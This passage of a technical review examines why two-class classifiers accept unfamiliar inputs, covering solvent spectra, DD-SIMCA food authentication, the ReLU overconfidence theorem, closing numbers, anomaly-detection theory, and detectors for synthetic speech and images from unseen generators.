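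The source of the spectra may have made the test even easier. The carbohydrate spectra came from a separate database, and Houston and colleagues had to resample them to match the solvent spectra. If the instruments or background signals differed, the autoencoder may have responded partly to those differences as well as to the chemistry. Measuring some of the familiar solvents on the same equipment as the carbohydrates would show how much this matters.

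The autoencoder might well reject an unfamiliar chlorinated solvent, and the two-step method would then label it non-chlorinated, which is the dangerous mistake for waste disposal. The method was never meant to recognise such a solvent, since its target class covers only three solvents. A laboratory could avoid the problem by sending rejected samples to a chemist instead of treating them as negative.

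Some newer systems have a separate answer for unfamiliar samples. *Through-bottle spectroscopy as a tool for quality control and anti-counterfeiting* (2026) describes a Raman method for checking brandy and cognac without opening the bottle. It uses principal component analysis, which summarises spectra by the few directions in which they vary most. The method compares a new spectrum with each known drink in these directions and computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold the user chooses, the method returns "not a known sample". Otherwise, it returns the closest known drink.

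### Outliers that lie between the known classes

Carbohydrates lie well outside the range of the solvents, but an unfamiliar sample can also fall between two familiar classes. Mahynski (2024) demonstrates this in *Classification Under Open Set Conditions* with a standard data set of four measurements per flower for three iris species. One species, versicolor, tends to lie between the other two. Mahynski trained several methods on 40 setosa and 40 virginica flowers and then gave them 40 versicolor flowers as well.

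| Method | Versicolor flowers rejected, of 40 | Known flowers rejected, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, then ordinary classifier | 37 | 12 |
| Single ellipse, then ordinary classifier | 2 | 12 |
| Classifier with a closed region for each species | 38 | 7 |
| Isolation forest, then classifier with closed regions | 39 | 15 |

An isolation forest is an outlier detector that makes random cuts through the data and measures how quickly they separate a sample from the rest. It can handle data with several separate clusters, unlike the ellipse, which surrounds both known species and the gap between them, where versicolor lies. The ellipse passed 38 of the 40 versicolor flowers on to the classifier, which called 34 of them virginica and 4 setosa. It rejected 12 known flowers, as many as the isolation forest did, but gave almost no protection against versicolor.

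These numbers are small, the known flowers were also the training flowers, and the ellipse used only two of the four measurements. But the result shows that a two-step classifier depends heavily on the shape of the region its detector treats as familiar. That shape is unknown for the solvent autoencoder. The autoencoder might reproduce the spectrum of an unfamiliar substance if it falls between those of familiar solvents, and the binary network would then have to classify the substance without any relevant training. Autoencoders can also reproduce inputs far outside their training data.

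The third row of the table also weakens the case for the two-step design. A classifier that draws a closed region around each species rejected one more versicolor flower than the isolation forest and lost five fewer known flowers. Adding the forest to this classifier rejected one more versicolor flower but lost eight more known ones. If the binary classifier can already reject unfamiliar samples, adding a separate detector may not be worth the additional known samples lost.

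### Diluted outliers and food fraud

An unfamiliar substance is also hard to detect when it makes up a small part of the sample. Suppose an autoencoder reproduces the familiar part of a mixture perfectly and misses the unfamiliar substance completely. The squared reconstruction error is then roughly proportional to the square of that substance's share. At a share of 5%, the error is about 0.25% of what the pure substance would produce, so a threshold that easily detects pure sugar could miss a small amount of it in a mixture.

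This is common in adulteration testing. *Spectral imaging and a one-class classifier for detecting elastane in cotton fabrics* (Mahlamäki, Schlapp-Hackl and colleagues, 2025) uses near-infrared imaging and a one-class model to detect just 2–6% elastane, a fibre that can interfere with recycling, in consumer fabrics. This difference is much subtler than the one between a solvent and a sugar.

Many food studies use a one-class method called DD-SIMCA (data-driven soft independent modelling of class analogy). It applies principal component analysis to the targets alone and then measures two distances for each new sample. The first is the distance from the sample to the flat surface defined by the principal components, which is similar to an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The second is the distance along that surface from the centre of the targets. Limiting both distances gives a closed boundary,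 which limiting the reconstruction error alone doesn't guarantee. The analyst chooses what share of genuine samples to reject and sets the limit from the statistical distribution of the targets' distances. This is less arbitrary than basing the limit on the worst training example.

*Exploring portable NIR spectroscopy in transmittance and reflectance modes* applies DD-SIMCA to Brazilian coffees with protected regional names. The models based on reflected light accepted every genuine sample in calibration and made no mistakes in validation, but this doesn't show how they would handle an adulterant that nobody tested. The paper also argues that classifiers trained to separate known classes are unsuitable for authentication, because nobody can foresee every way of adulterating coffee. This is a good reason to include a one-class model, but the solvent results suggest it needn't replace the binary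 one.

*Novel Analytical Workflow for Tracing Synthetic Caffeine Adulteration in Amazonian Guaraná* uses a more demanding set of test samples. The researchers had 40 authentic samples of guaraná, a caffeine-rich seed, from the Maués region of Brazil. They built the DD-SIMCA model with 27 of them and tested it on the other 13 and on 120 samples they had adulterated in the laboratory. They then applied the model to 18 commercial products that they hadn't used to build or tune it. They took rejection to mean only that a sample was inconsistent with authentic Maués guaraná, since rejection doesn't prove any particular kind of fraud.

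### Rejecting unfamiliar spectra with neural networks

Binary and multi-class neural networks in spectroscopy can also include a test for unfamiliar samples. In *Encoding PGAA Spectra as Images for Material Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mahynski, Sheen and colleagues (2025) identify materials from the gamma rays they emit under neutron bombardment, and propose adding such tests to catch materials absent from training. In a tutorial based on this work, *Classifying 1D Spectra with Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)*, Mahynski trains networks on ten materials and sets aside three others (carbon powder, phosphate rock and a zirconium alloy) as a possible challenge. The simpler networks, which read the spectra directly, are almost perfectly accurate on the ten known materials, but as with the solvents, that accuracy doesn't show how they would handle the other three.

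Another approach is to identify what an unfamiliar sample most resembles. *Deep Learning-Enhanced Raman Microspectroscopy Enables Rapid Microbial Classification and Captures Phylogenetic Relationships* reports a network that identified 11 species of microbe with 99.7% accuracy from 6,600 single-cell spectra. Because such classifiers often fail on species outside their reference data, the researchers also used the network's internal features to arrange the microbes in a tree. When they added five unknown strains, each consistently appeared near its closest genetic relatives. This can be more useful to a clinic or laboratory than a bare rejection, but the result is preliminary because the researchers tested so few strains.

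Negative examples can also train a network to reject unfamiliar samples. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) uses 40 classes of chemicals: 20 that the network must recognise, 10 irrelevant ones used as background examples, and 10 left out of training. The study reports that this approach greatly reduced false positives on the unseen chemicals while keeping accuracy high on the known ones. This is a broader test than one on 24 carbohydrates, because the ten unseen classes include a variety of chemicals.

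## Neural networks far from their training data: why a two-class boundary stays open

In the solvent experiments, classifiers that made few mistakes on solvents misclassified sugars and salts. More training data would not necessarily have helped, because even the best possible two-class rule can accept an input that looks nothing like a target, as an example with a single measurement per object shows.

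Suppose that targets follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that negatives follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and that the two are equally common. The log-odds of an input x are the natural logarithm of the probability that x is a target divided by the probability that it is a negative. Here they come to

(x − 4)²/2 − x²/2 = 8 − 4x

The log-odds are zero at x = 2, so the most accurate two-class rule accepts everything below 2 and rejects everything above it. An input at −10 has log-odds of 48, so the rule classifies it as a target with near certainty, even though one would have to draw about 10²³ targets to expect one below −10. An input at +20 has log-odds of −72, so the rule rejects it. If the input is an outlier, rejecting it is correct, but only because it happened to fall on the negatives' side of the boundary.

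A one-class rule that accepts inputs between −1.96 and 1.96 keeps 95% of the targets and rejects both strange inputs. It is slightly less accurate on familiar inputs, at 96.5% against 97.7%. If every outlier resembles the one at −10, the two-class rule has an outlier rejection rate R of 0 and the one-class rule has an R of 1. The one-class rule is then more accurate overall once outliers exceed 0.0126/(0.0126 + 1), or about 1.2%, of inputs. If half the outliers fall on each side, this threshold rises to about 2.5%.

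### A ratio of two densities

With s as the share of targets among the training examples, and p_T and p_N as the densities of targets and negatives, the probability that a two-class model tries to estimate is

P(target | x) = s·p_T(x) / (s·p_T(x) + (1 − s)·p_N(x))

Only the ratio of the densities matters. At −10 the densities are about 8 × 10⁻²³ and 1 × 10⁻⁴³, both effectively zero, but their ratio is about 7 × 10²⁰. No training set of realistic size has an example of either class there, so this ratio comes from the assumed shape of the two distributions and can't be checked against the data.

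A small change in that shape can reverse the classification. If the negatives' standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1, the boundary would move only from 2 to about 1.75, but the log-odds at −10 would fall from 48 to −6. The best two-class rule would then accept inputs between about −8.1 and 1.75 and reject the one at −10.

A one-class rule puts a threshold on p_T alone, and an absence of targets is evidence about p_T. If none of 1,000 training targets falls below −5, the true share of targets there is probably under 0.3%, so rejecting the whole region costs little. No similar argument works for the ratio, because zero targets and zero negatives leave it undetermined. (Estimating p_T is itself hard when inputs have many dimensions, and density models of images can fail badly.)

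The two-class answer at −10 is still correct if every input comes from one of these two distributions, because the input would then almost certainly be a target. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which distance is a bad reason for doubt. Models had to predict an oscillating function far from the training data, where a model that had recovered the exact rule could settle 56.3% of the queries. Groups of neural networks were confidently wrong on those queries, and uncertainty measures based on distance ranked the same queries as the most doubtful. This is a fair objection to rejecting inputs purely because they are far from the training data, but it has less force for a waste laboratory, which has no exact rule for everything that might be in a bottle.

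### Why ReLU networks become certain

The straight line 8 − 4x grows without limit, and most common neural networks behave similarly. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof, which covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, goes roughly as follows.

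1. For any given input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its outputs have the form f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and vector a.
2. Each pattern holds in a convex region with flat sides, and there are finitely many regions.
3. Take an input x and scale it up by a factor α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't come back to it. The ray can therefore cross only finitely many regions, and beyond some point it stays in one of them for good.
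4. In that last region, the output for class k is α·(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls away from the others at a constant rate as α grows.
5. The softmax function, which turns outputs into confidences that sum to 1, depends on the exponentials of these differences. The leading class's confidence therefore tends to 1.

For example, if the log-odds in the last region of a two-class network were 0.5α − 3, the confidence would be 88% at α = 10 and 99.9% at α = 20.

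The theorem's only condition is that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If two classes had the same row, the gap between their scores would not grow along a ray. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. The result also excludes rays on which two classes tie exactly, but these are a negligible fraction of all rays.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the outputs by a constant before the softmax. This only moves the point at which the network's confidence approaches 100%. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because confidence is high on inputs far from the training data.

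The theorem doesn't determine which class gets the high confidence. A two-class network could in principle be confident along every ray that the input is negative, which would close its boundary. In the one-dimensional example, take a network that computes 8 − 4x and subtract one more unit, 20·max(0, −x − 5). The log-odds at −10 change from 48 to −52, so the network now rejects that input. The extra unit outputs zero for every x above −5, which almost certainly includes the whole training set, so adding it doesn't change the training error. Two-class boundaries stay open because closing them doesn't reduce the training error, even though the network could represent a closed one.

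### How far away "far" is

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out. They measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for those trained on photographed house numbers (SVHN), and 8.1 and 9.9 for those trained on small photographs of objects in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a hundred classes (CIFAR-100).

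Most of the scaled images had values outside the permitted range, so the researchers also clipped the values to that range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still got a confidence above 95%. Clipping noise scaled by 28 leaves about 96% of its values at the maximum, so many of these images were almost entirely white. High confidence on unfamiliar inputs can therefore occur within the permitted range, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it there.

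Some inputs, such as time, have no natural limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) derives a version of the theorem for networks that predict a patient's disease class at a future date. On real data, the limiting behaviour appears at horizons that matter in practice, such as a few years after the patient's last observations.

Many recent networks use smoother units than ReLU, and Rocha and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't automatically extend to them. They measured a network that uses one such unit, the GELU, and its output kept growing in magnitude on both sides of the data. The GELU's shape suggests that the output should level off on one side, because the unit approaches a straight line in one direction and zero in the other.

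Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values within a layer to a fixed average and spread for each input, can stop this growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. Without layer normalisation, there is always some finite training set that makes the output, averaged over random starting values, grow without limit away from the data. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the average output stays bounded for every training set. In their small experiments with ordinary networks, outputs without layer normalisation continued in a straight line beyond the data, while outputs with it soon levelled off.

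These results are about predicting numbers, so they don't directly cover a classifier's confidence. Even if they did, a limit on the log-odds could still allow high confidence, since log-odds of 10 already mean 99.995%. The boundary can also stay open when the output levels off, because a network whose output settles at a positive value along some ray accepts everything further out. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the guarantee depends on how training proceeds, since some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data as well as possible and still have unbounded outputs.

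### Networks that measure distance

A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves differently far from the data. Each of its units responds to the distance between the input and a stored point, and the response fades to zero as the distance grows. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, the stored points are the training examples x_l, and the output for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

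where γ controls how quickly the response fades. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, K the number of classes, and α the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Hein and colleagues prove that every class's confidence is within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + K·ε))

With K = 2, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is log(10/0.0953), or about 4.65, so r must be at least about 2.2. Any input further than that from every training example gets a confidence between 45% and 55% for each class. The distance isn't very sensitive to the weights, since raising α to 1,000 only increases it to about 3.0.

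Near-even odds don't guarantee rejection, because a two-class rule that accepts whenever the target is the likelier class would still accept a distant input with a target probability of 51%. To benefit from the theorem, the operator has to add a rule, such as accepting only if the target's probability is above 90%. On a ReLU network, the same rule may accept everything along a ray. Another option is to add a constant to the log-odds. If the constant is −3, the log-odds approach −3 far from the data and the target's probability approaches 5%, so the classifier rejects distant inputs by default.

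A ReLU network can also supply the features for a separate density model. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, relies on an earlier theorem that uses the same argument about rays. In the last region, the network's features grow steadily with α, so they move away from the features of the training data and their estimated density tends to zero. The growth that makes a softmax certain therefore lowers the density model's evidence. The theorem needs the stronger condition that the rows of each V are linearly independent, and it too concerns inputs infinitely far away.

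### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce confidence through training. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. Each training batch was half labelled training images and half noise images, with a penalty on the network's confidence in its top class for the noise images. They call this confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). In a stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), they first altered each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible, then applied the penalty to the altered image.

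The figures below are mean confidences in the likeliest class for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
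| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Neither method made the network less accurate on CIFAR-10. Both eliminated high confidence on noise, but only ACET did so on altered noise. Confidence also fell a great deal on house numbers, but not on photographs of other objects or of classrooms. Training on noise seems to reduce a network's confidence on noise and on some images with simple structure, but here it had little effect on unfamiliar photographs.

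The theorem still applies to a network trained with ACET, because the network is still made of ReLUs. The median scaling factor that produced 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digits, but it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

In a later comparison, *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit on house numbers. ACET reduced a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on them only from 84.2% to 82.2%, and raised that of CIFAR-100 networks from 48.3% to 62.9%. On uniform random noise it worked as well as before, reducing the CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 87.5% to the minimum of 10%. The two studies probably used different networks, since the ordinary one had an error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.9% in the original study. The effect on house numbers may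 depend on details of the network or the training, since it mostly failed to reappear even though the effect on noise did.

Tang and colleagues train on artificial images that lie between familiar ones. An autoencoder compresses each training image to a short code. They divide the space of codes into cells, one per training image, pick neighbouring cells whose codes point in very different directions, and blend the two. The autoencoder then turns the blend back into an image, on which they train the classifier to spread its confidence evenly. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers to 13.2% and on CIFAR-100 to 64.8%, while its test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, confidence on CIFAR-10 images rose from 56.3% to 61.9%. (Outlier exposure, a related approach, uses real images from unrelated collections as the extra negatives.)

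### Open space risk and closing numbers

All of these remedies change the confidence at particular points. Another approach is to measure how much empty, or "open", space a classifier accepts. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer et al., 2013) introduced such a measure, called open space risk. It is the fraction of the accepted volume that is open space, calculated within some large ball around the data. A classifier should keep this fraction low while also making few errors on its training examples.

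If the ball in the one-dimensional example runs from −100 to 100 and everything outside −4 to 8 counts as open space, the two-class rule accepts an interval of length 102, from −100 to 2. Of that length, 96 is open space, so the rule's open space risk is 96/102, or about 0.94. A larger ball would bring the risk closer to 1. The one-class rule accepts only inputs between −1.96 and 1.96, none of which are in open space, so its risk is 0.

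Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, ask how many simple units a classifier needs to enclose a region at all. They define the closing number of a type of unit as the smallest number of such units whose accepted regions can overlap in a closed region with some volume. In n dimensions:

| Type of unit | What one unit accepts | Closing number | Shape enclosed in the plane |
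|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function | Everything within some distance of a point | 1 | Circle |
| Equality separator | Everything close to a flat surface, on either side | n | Parallelogram |
| Half-space | Everything on one side of a flat surface | n + 1 | Triangle |

They propose the equality separator, which accepts x if |w·x + b| ≤ ε. In the plane, the accepted region is a strip between two parallel lines. One strip extends infinitely in both directions, but two strips that cross enclose a parallelogram. In n dimensions, each strip limits one direction, so n strips are enough to enclose a bounded region, and almost any choice of n directions works.

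The half-spaces defined by ReLU and sigmoid units must also face the right way to enclose a bounded region. If three half-planes all contain a given point and their edges face in random directions, they enclose a triangle only one time in four. Otherwise, the region they share extends forever in some direction. For n + 1 half-spaces in n dimensions, the chance of enclosing a bounded region is 1 in 2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for n = 10. Training doesn't choose directions at random, but nothing in an ordinary two-class objective favours arrangements that enclose a bounded region.

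For a neural network, the closing number is the minimum number of units a layer needs to enclose a region in the space of the layer before it. The first layer of the locally connected network that Houston and colleagues used on solvents has far fewer. It reduces about 2,470 readings to ten weighted sums, which leaves about 2,460 independent ways to change a spectrum without changing any of the sums. The later layers can't detect such a change however they are trained, so the region the network accepts can't be closed. Real spectra can't vary in all these ways, so this doesn't prove that the network will accept any particular substance. The autoencoder had the same first layer, but it compares its output with the input spectrum. A large enough change that leaves the sums the same raises its reconstruction error, because the input moves away while the output stays the same.

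### Tests on seen and unseen anomalies

Lau and colleagues tested whether units with lower closing numbers reject unfamiliar negatives better when training includes some negatives. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that are flagged. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gets a score equal to the share of anomalies in the test set.

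In an experiment on artificial data, the normal points lay on a circle of radius 1, the training anomalies on a circle of radius 2, and the test anomalies on a circle of radius 0.5. Random guessing would score 0.75. A two-class support vector machine scored 0.54, and an ordinary neural network with half-space units scored 0.62. Both did worse than guessing, probably because the training anomalies lay outside the circle of normal points and the test anomalies lay inside it. A one-class support vector machine scored 0.83. An equality separator scored a perfect 1.00, both with a Gaussian-type kernel and as the output of a network with hidden RBF units.

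This test requires more than a closed boundary. A disc of radius 1.5 has a closed boundary and separates the training classes perfectly, but it contains all the inner anomalies. To reject them, a classifier must learn that normal points lie on a thin ring.

Their test on network intrusions is more realistic. The training data contained normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with requests. The test data also included attacks that probe a system for weaknesses, gain extra privileges on it or break in remotely.

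| Method | Denial of service (seen) | Probe | Privilege | Remote access | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.435 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.220 | 0.569 |
| Network, half-space units | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.016 | 0.180 | 0.877 |
| Network, equality separators | 0.974 | 0.717 | 0.045 | 0.510 | 0.941 |
| Network, RBF units | 0.356 | 0.213 | 0.010 | 0.228 | 0.406 |
| Two-class support vector machine | 0.959 | 0.787 | 0.037 | 0.524 | 0.948 |
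| One-class support vector machine | 0.779 | 0.827 | 0.405 | 0.760 | 0.897 |

The network with equality separators outperformed the half-space network on the seen attacks and on two of the three unseen kinds. It was slightly worse on probes, although its results there varied widely between runs. On remote access attacks, the half-space network did worse than random guessing.

RBF units have the lowest closing number but failed even on the seen attacks. They hardly respond to inputs far from their centres, so they provide little signal for training when the data have many dimensions. Networks with RBF units also failed on thyroid data with 21 measurements per patient, scoring 0.103 overall, compared with 0.615 for half-spaces and 0.726 for equality separators. Lau and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between learning from the training data and rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

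The one-class support vector machine did better than every neural network on all three unseen kinds of attack. On the seen kind, it did much worse than the networks with half-spaces or equality separators, but better than the one with RBF units. Its overall score is lower than the two-class version's, but that score depends on the mix of attacks. Judging by the scores for random guessing, denial of service makes up about 58% of the attacks in the test. With a larger share of unseen attacks, the ranking could well reverse, as it did for the solvents when the share of outliers rose.

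### A one-class method as a two-class method with a chosen background

One-class and two-class rules differ less than they seem to. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) proves that detecting anomalies is equivalent to binary classification against a background distribution that the user chooses.

Call the distribution of normal data Q and the background µ. Let h(x) be the density of Q relative to µ, which is how much more concentrated the normal data are at x than the background. The user also picks a level ρ, and an input is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ. Now imagine a two-class problem in which a share s = 1/(1 + ρ) of the examples come from Q, labelled positive, and the rest come from µ, labelled negative. The probability that x is positive is

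s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

This is above one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ. The best rule for the imaginary two-class problem is therefore the best rule for detecting anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that as a classifier's error on the two-class problem approaches the minimum, the region it accepts approaches the correct one.

The one-dimensional example shows how much the background matters. With the targets as Q and µ spread evenly from −100 to 100 (a density of 0.005), the best rule at ρ = 1 accepts inputs between about −2.96 and 2.96. The one-class rule with limits at ±1.96 corresponds to ρ = 11.7, or a two-class problem in which about 92% of the examples are background. If µ is instead the distribution of the known negatives, centred on 4, the best rule at ρ = 1 accepts everything below 2, including the input at −10. This is the ordinary two-class rule. Both rules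 come from the same theory and differ only in the assumed location of the negatives.

Tax's evenly spread negatives are one such choice of background, and Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular density methods implicitly use the same one. An even spread isn't neutral, partly because it depends on the units of measurement. Concentrations spread evenly on an ordinary scale are uneven on a logarithmic one. Its advantage is that it gives some weight to every part of the range, whereas the known negatives in the example give almost none to the region around −10.

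The result also justifies the common trick of generating artificial negatives from µ and training an ordinary binary classifier on them. Steinwart and colleagues built a support vector machine this way and proved that, with enough data and suitable settings, its error approaches the lowest possible. They tested it with a uniform background distribution on 16 months of outgoing traffic from one computer, summarised as 11,664 hourly records of 12 features each. Their method and a mixture of normal distributions did much better than the one-class support vector machine at nearly all values of ρ. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class machine, since it isn't designed around a background distribution.

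Training with artificial negatives becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. A normal region that covers half the range of each of 12 features fills 1/4,096 of the space, so only two or three of the 10,000 artificial negatives used for training would fall inside it. With 2,470 readings per spectrum, practically none would land near a real solvent. The classifier could then separate real spectra from random ones without learning anything precise about solvents. Steinwart and colleagues also warn that their justification applies only when the artificial negatives are drawn from the chosen µ and the classifier is adjusted to match, and that other ways of making them may work badly.

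Users often want to catch a particular kind of anomaly, such as an intrusion, hidden among unlabelled data. If µ were the true distribution of intrusions and ρ were twice their share of the data, the anomaly detector would be the best possible intrusion detector. But nobody knows that distribution, so users have to guess it, and more data on normal traffic can't correct a bad guess. A detector may be nearly perfect against the guessed distribution and still miss most real intrusions.

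Steinwart and colleagues object to ranking anomaly detectors by their errors on labelled benchmarks, because the ranking depends on how well the background distribution each method implicitly assumes happens to match the benchmark's anomalies.

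## Detecting synthetic speech, images and text from unseen generators

Developers train synthetic-media detectors on fakes from the generators available at the time, but the detectors then have to judge fakes from newer ones. If the target class is genuine media, a fake from a new generator may be a negative outlier. Zhang, Jiang and Duan (2020), in *One-class Learning Towards Synthetic Voice Spoofing Detection*, argue that this makes the task a good fit for one-class methods. Current fakes can't represent those from future generators, whereas a large collection of genuine speech from varied speakers can represent the genuine speech that a detector will receive later.

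Unlike the sugars in the solvent experiments, these outliers are designed to resemble the target class. A speech synthesiser, for example, is built to sound like a person. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), which describes a widely used collection of fake speech, reports that a speaker verification system scored the output of two synthesis methods as a closer match to the speakers than genuine recordings. A closed boundary around genuine media excludes distant inputs, but a good fake may fall inside it.

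### A one-class loss for synthetic speech

Zhang and colleagues used the part of the ASVspoof 2019 data that covers text-to-speech and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Each method of producing fakes is called an attack and has a number.

| | Training set | Development set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 2,580 | 2,548 | 7,355 |
| Fake recordings | 22,800 | 22,296 | 63,882 |
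| Attacks used for the fakes | A01 to A06 | A01 to A06 | A07 to A19 |

Eleven of the 13 evaluation attacks are new. The other two, A16 and A19, use the same algorithms as A04 and A06 but with different training data.

The detector is a neural network that converts each recording into an embedding, here a list of 256 numbers. The ordinary two-class loss, softmax, pulls genuine speech towards one direction in the embedding space and fakes towards the opposite direction. A variant called AM-Softmax also squeezes each class into a tight bundle. Zhang and colleagues thought it reasonable to do this to genuine speech, but feared that doing it to the fakes would overfit the network to the known attacks. Their own loss, OC-Softmax, has a single direction w for genuine speech and minimises

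(1/N) · Σᵢ log(1 + exp(α · sᵢ · (mᵢ − cos θᵢ)))

where θᵢ is the angle between w and the embedding of recording i, and α = 20 controls how steeply the penalty rises. For genuine recordings, s is +1 and m is 0.9. For fakes, s is −1 and m is 0.2. The angles with those cosines are about 26° and 78°, so the loss pulls genuine speech to within 26° of w and pushes fakes beyond 78°.

The loss is about 8 for a genuine recording at 60° from w and about 6 for a fake at the same angle. For a fake it drops to 0.02 at 90° and almost zero at 150°, so the loss barely depends on where fakes lie once they are far enough from w.

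This makes "fake" the default label for most of the embedding space. In 256 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction falls within 78° of w less than once in a thousand times. But the embeddings of new fakes aren't random. The network computes them from whatever features separated the two classes in training, so a new fake that lacks the known flaws can have an embedding close to those of genuine speech. As with the first layer of the solvent network, a region that is closed in the embedding space needn't be closed in the space of recordings.

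The equal error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Loss | Known attacks (development) | Evaluation attacks | A17 only | A18 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.35 | 4.69 | 23.48 | 0.20 |
| AM-Softmax | 0.43 | 3.26 | 13.45 | 4.27 |
| OC-Softmax | 0.20 | 2.19 | 9.22 | 0.90 |

All three losses did well on known attacks, and OC-Softmax did best on the evaluation set. Its advantage over AM-Softmax comes from two of the 13 attacks in that set, A17 and A18. On the other eleven, the simple average of the error rates is 0.39% for AM-Softmax, 0.52% for OC-Softmax and 1.37% for softmax. OC-Softmax had the lowest error on only three of the 13. It seems to have helped most by reducing the error on the worst attack, which may well be what an operator wants.

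The gap between AM-Softmax and OC-Softmax is also small enough for chance to matter. *Bridging the Spoof Gap* (2023) reports that one baseline system's equal error rate ranged from 1.19% to 2.06% depending on the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026) compares eight training objectives for speech detectors and finds that the error rate changed more with the seed than with the objective. However, *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) cites several comparative studies that support using OC-Softmax against unknown attacks.

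OC-Softmax has the boundary of a one-class classifier, but its training data included 22,800 fakes. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) draws the same distinction. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a one-class support vector machine to embeddings from a network trained with a two-class loss. Its equal error rate was 4.44%, hardly better than that of plain softmax. Fitting a tight boundary afterwards helped little when the embedding had not been trained for one.

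Researchers have since moved to harder data. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection with many more speakers and recording conditions, in which attackers tested their fakes against stand-in detectors while making them. The training fakes come from eight text-to-speech systems, and the evaluation set introduces 16 attacks (*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, 2025). The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) has an equal error rate of 3.60% on this evaluation set, but its rate for individual attacks ranges from 0.48% to 7.74%. As with A17 in the older data, the overall rate is a poor guide to how well a detector will handle a new attack.

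### "Real" as the default label for images

Image detectors of the same period often failed much more severely. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) tested a standard binary detector, a network trained on 360,000 real images and 360,000 fakes, all from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images that a second network will classify as real. The detector was tested on images from other GANs, from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, and from an open-source version of DALL-E, which builds an image piece by piece.

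| Generator | Type | Real images labelled real | Fakes labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E (open-source version) | Autoregressive | 99.6% | 4.9% |

On latent diffusion, the detector called almost every image real, and its outlier rejection rate R was just 0.03. Because half the images were real, its accuracy was 51%, about what random guessing would give.

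Ojha and colleagues examined the network's internal features to find out why. ProGAN's images formed one compact cluster, while real images, including those used to train the diffusion model, were mixed with diffusion images in another. The network had learned to recognise ProGAN's images and labelled everything else "real", which the researchers call a sink class.

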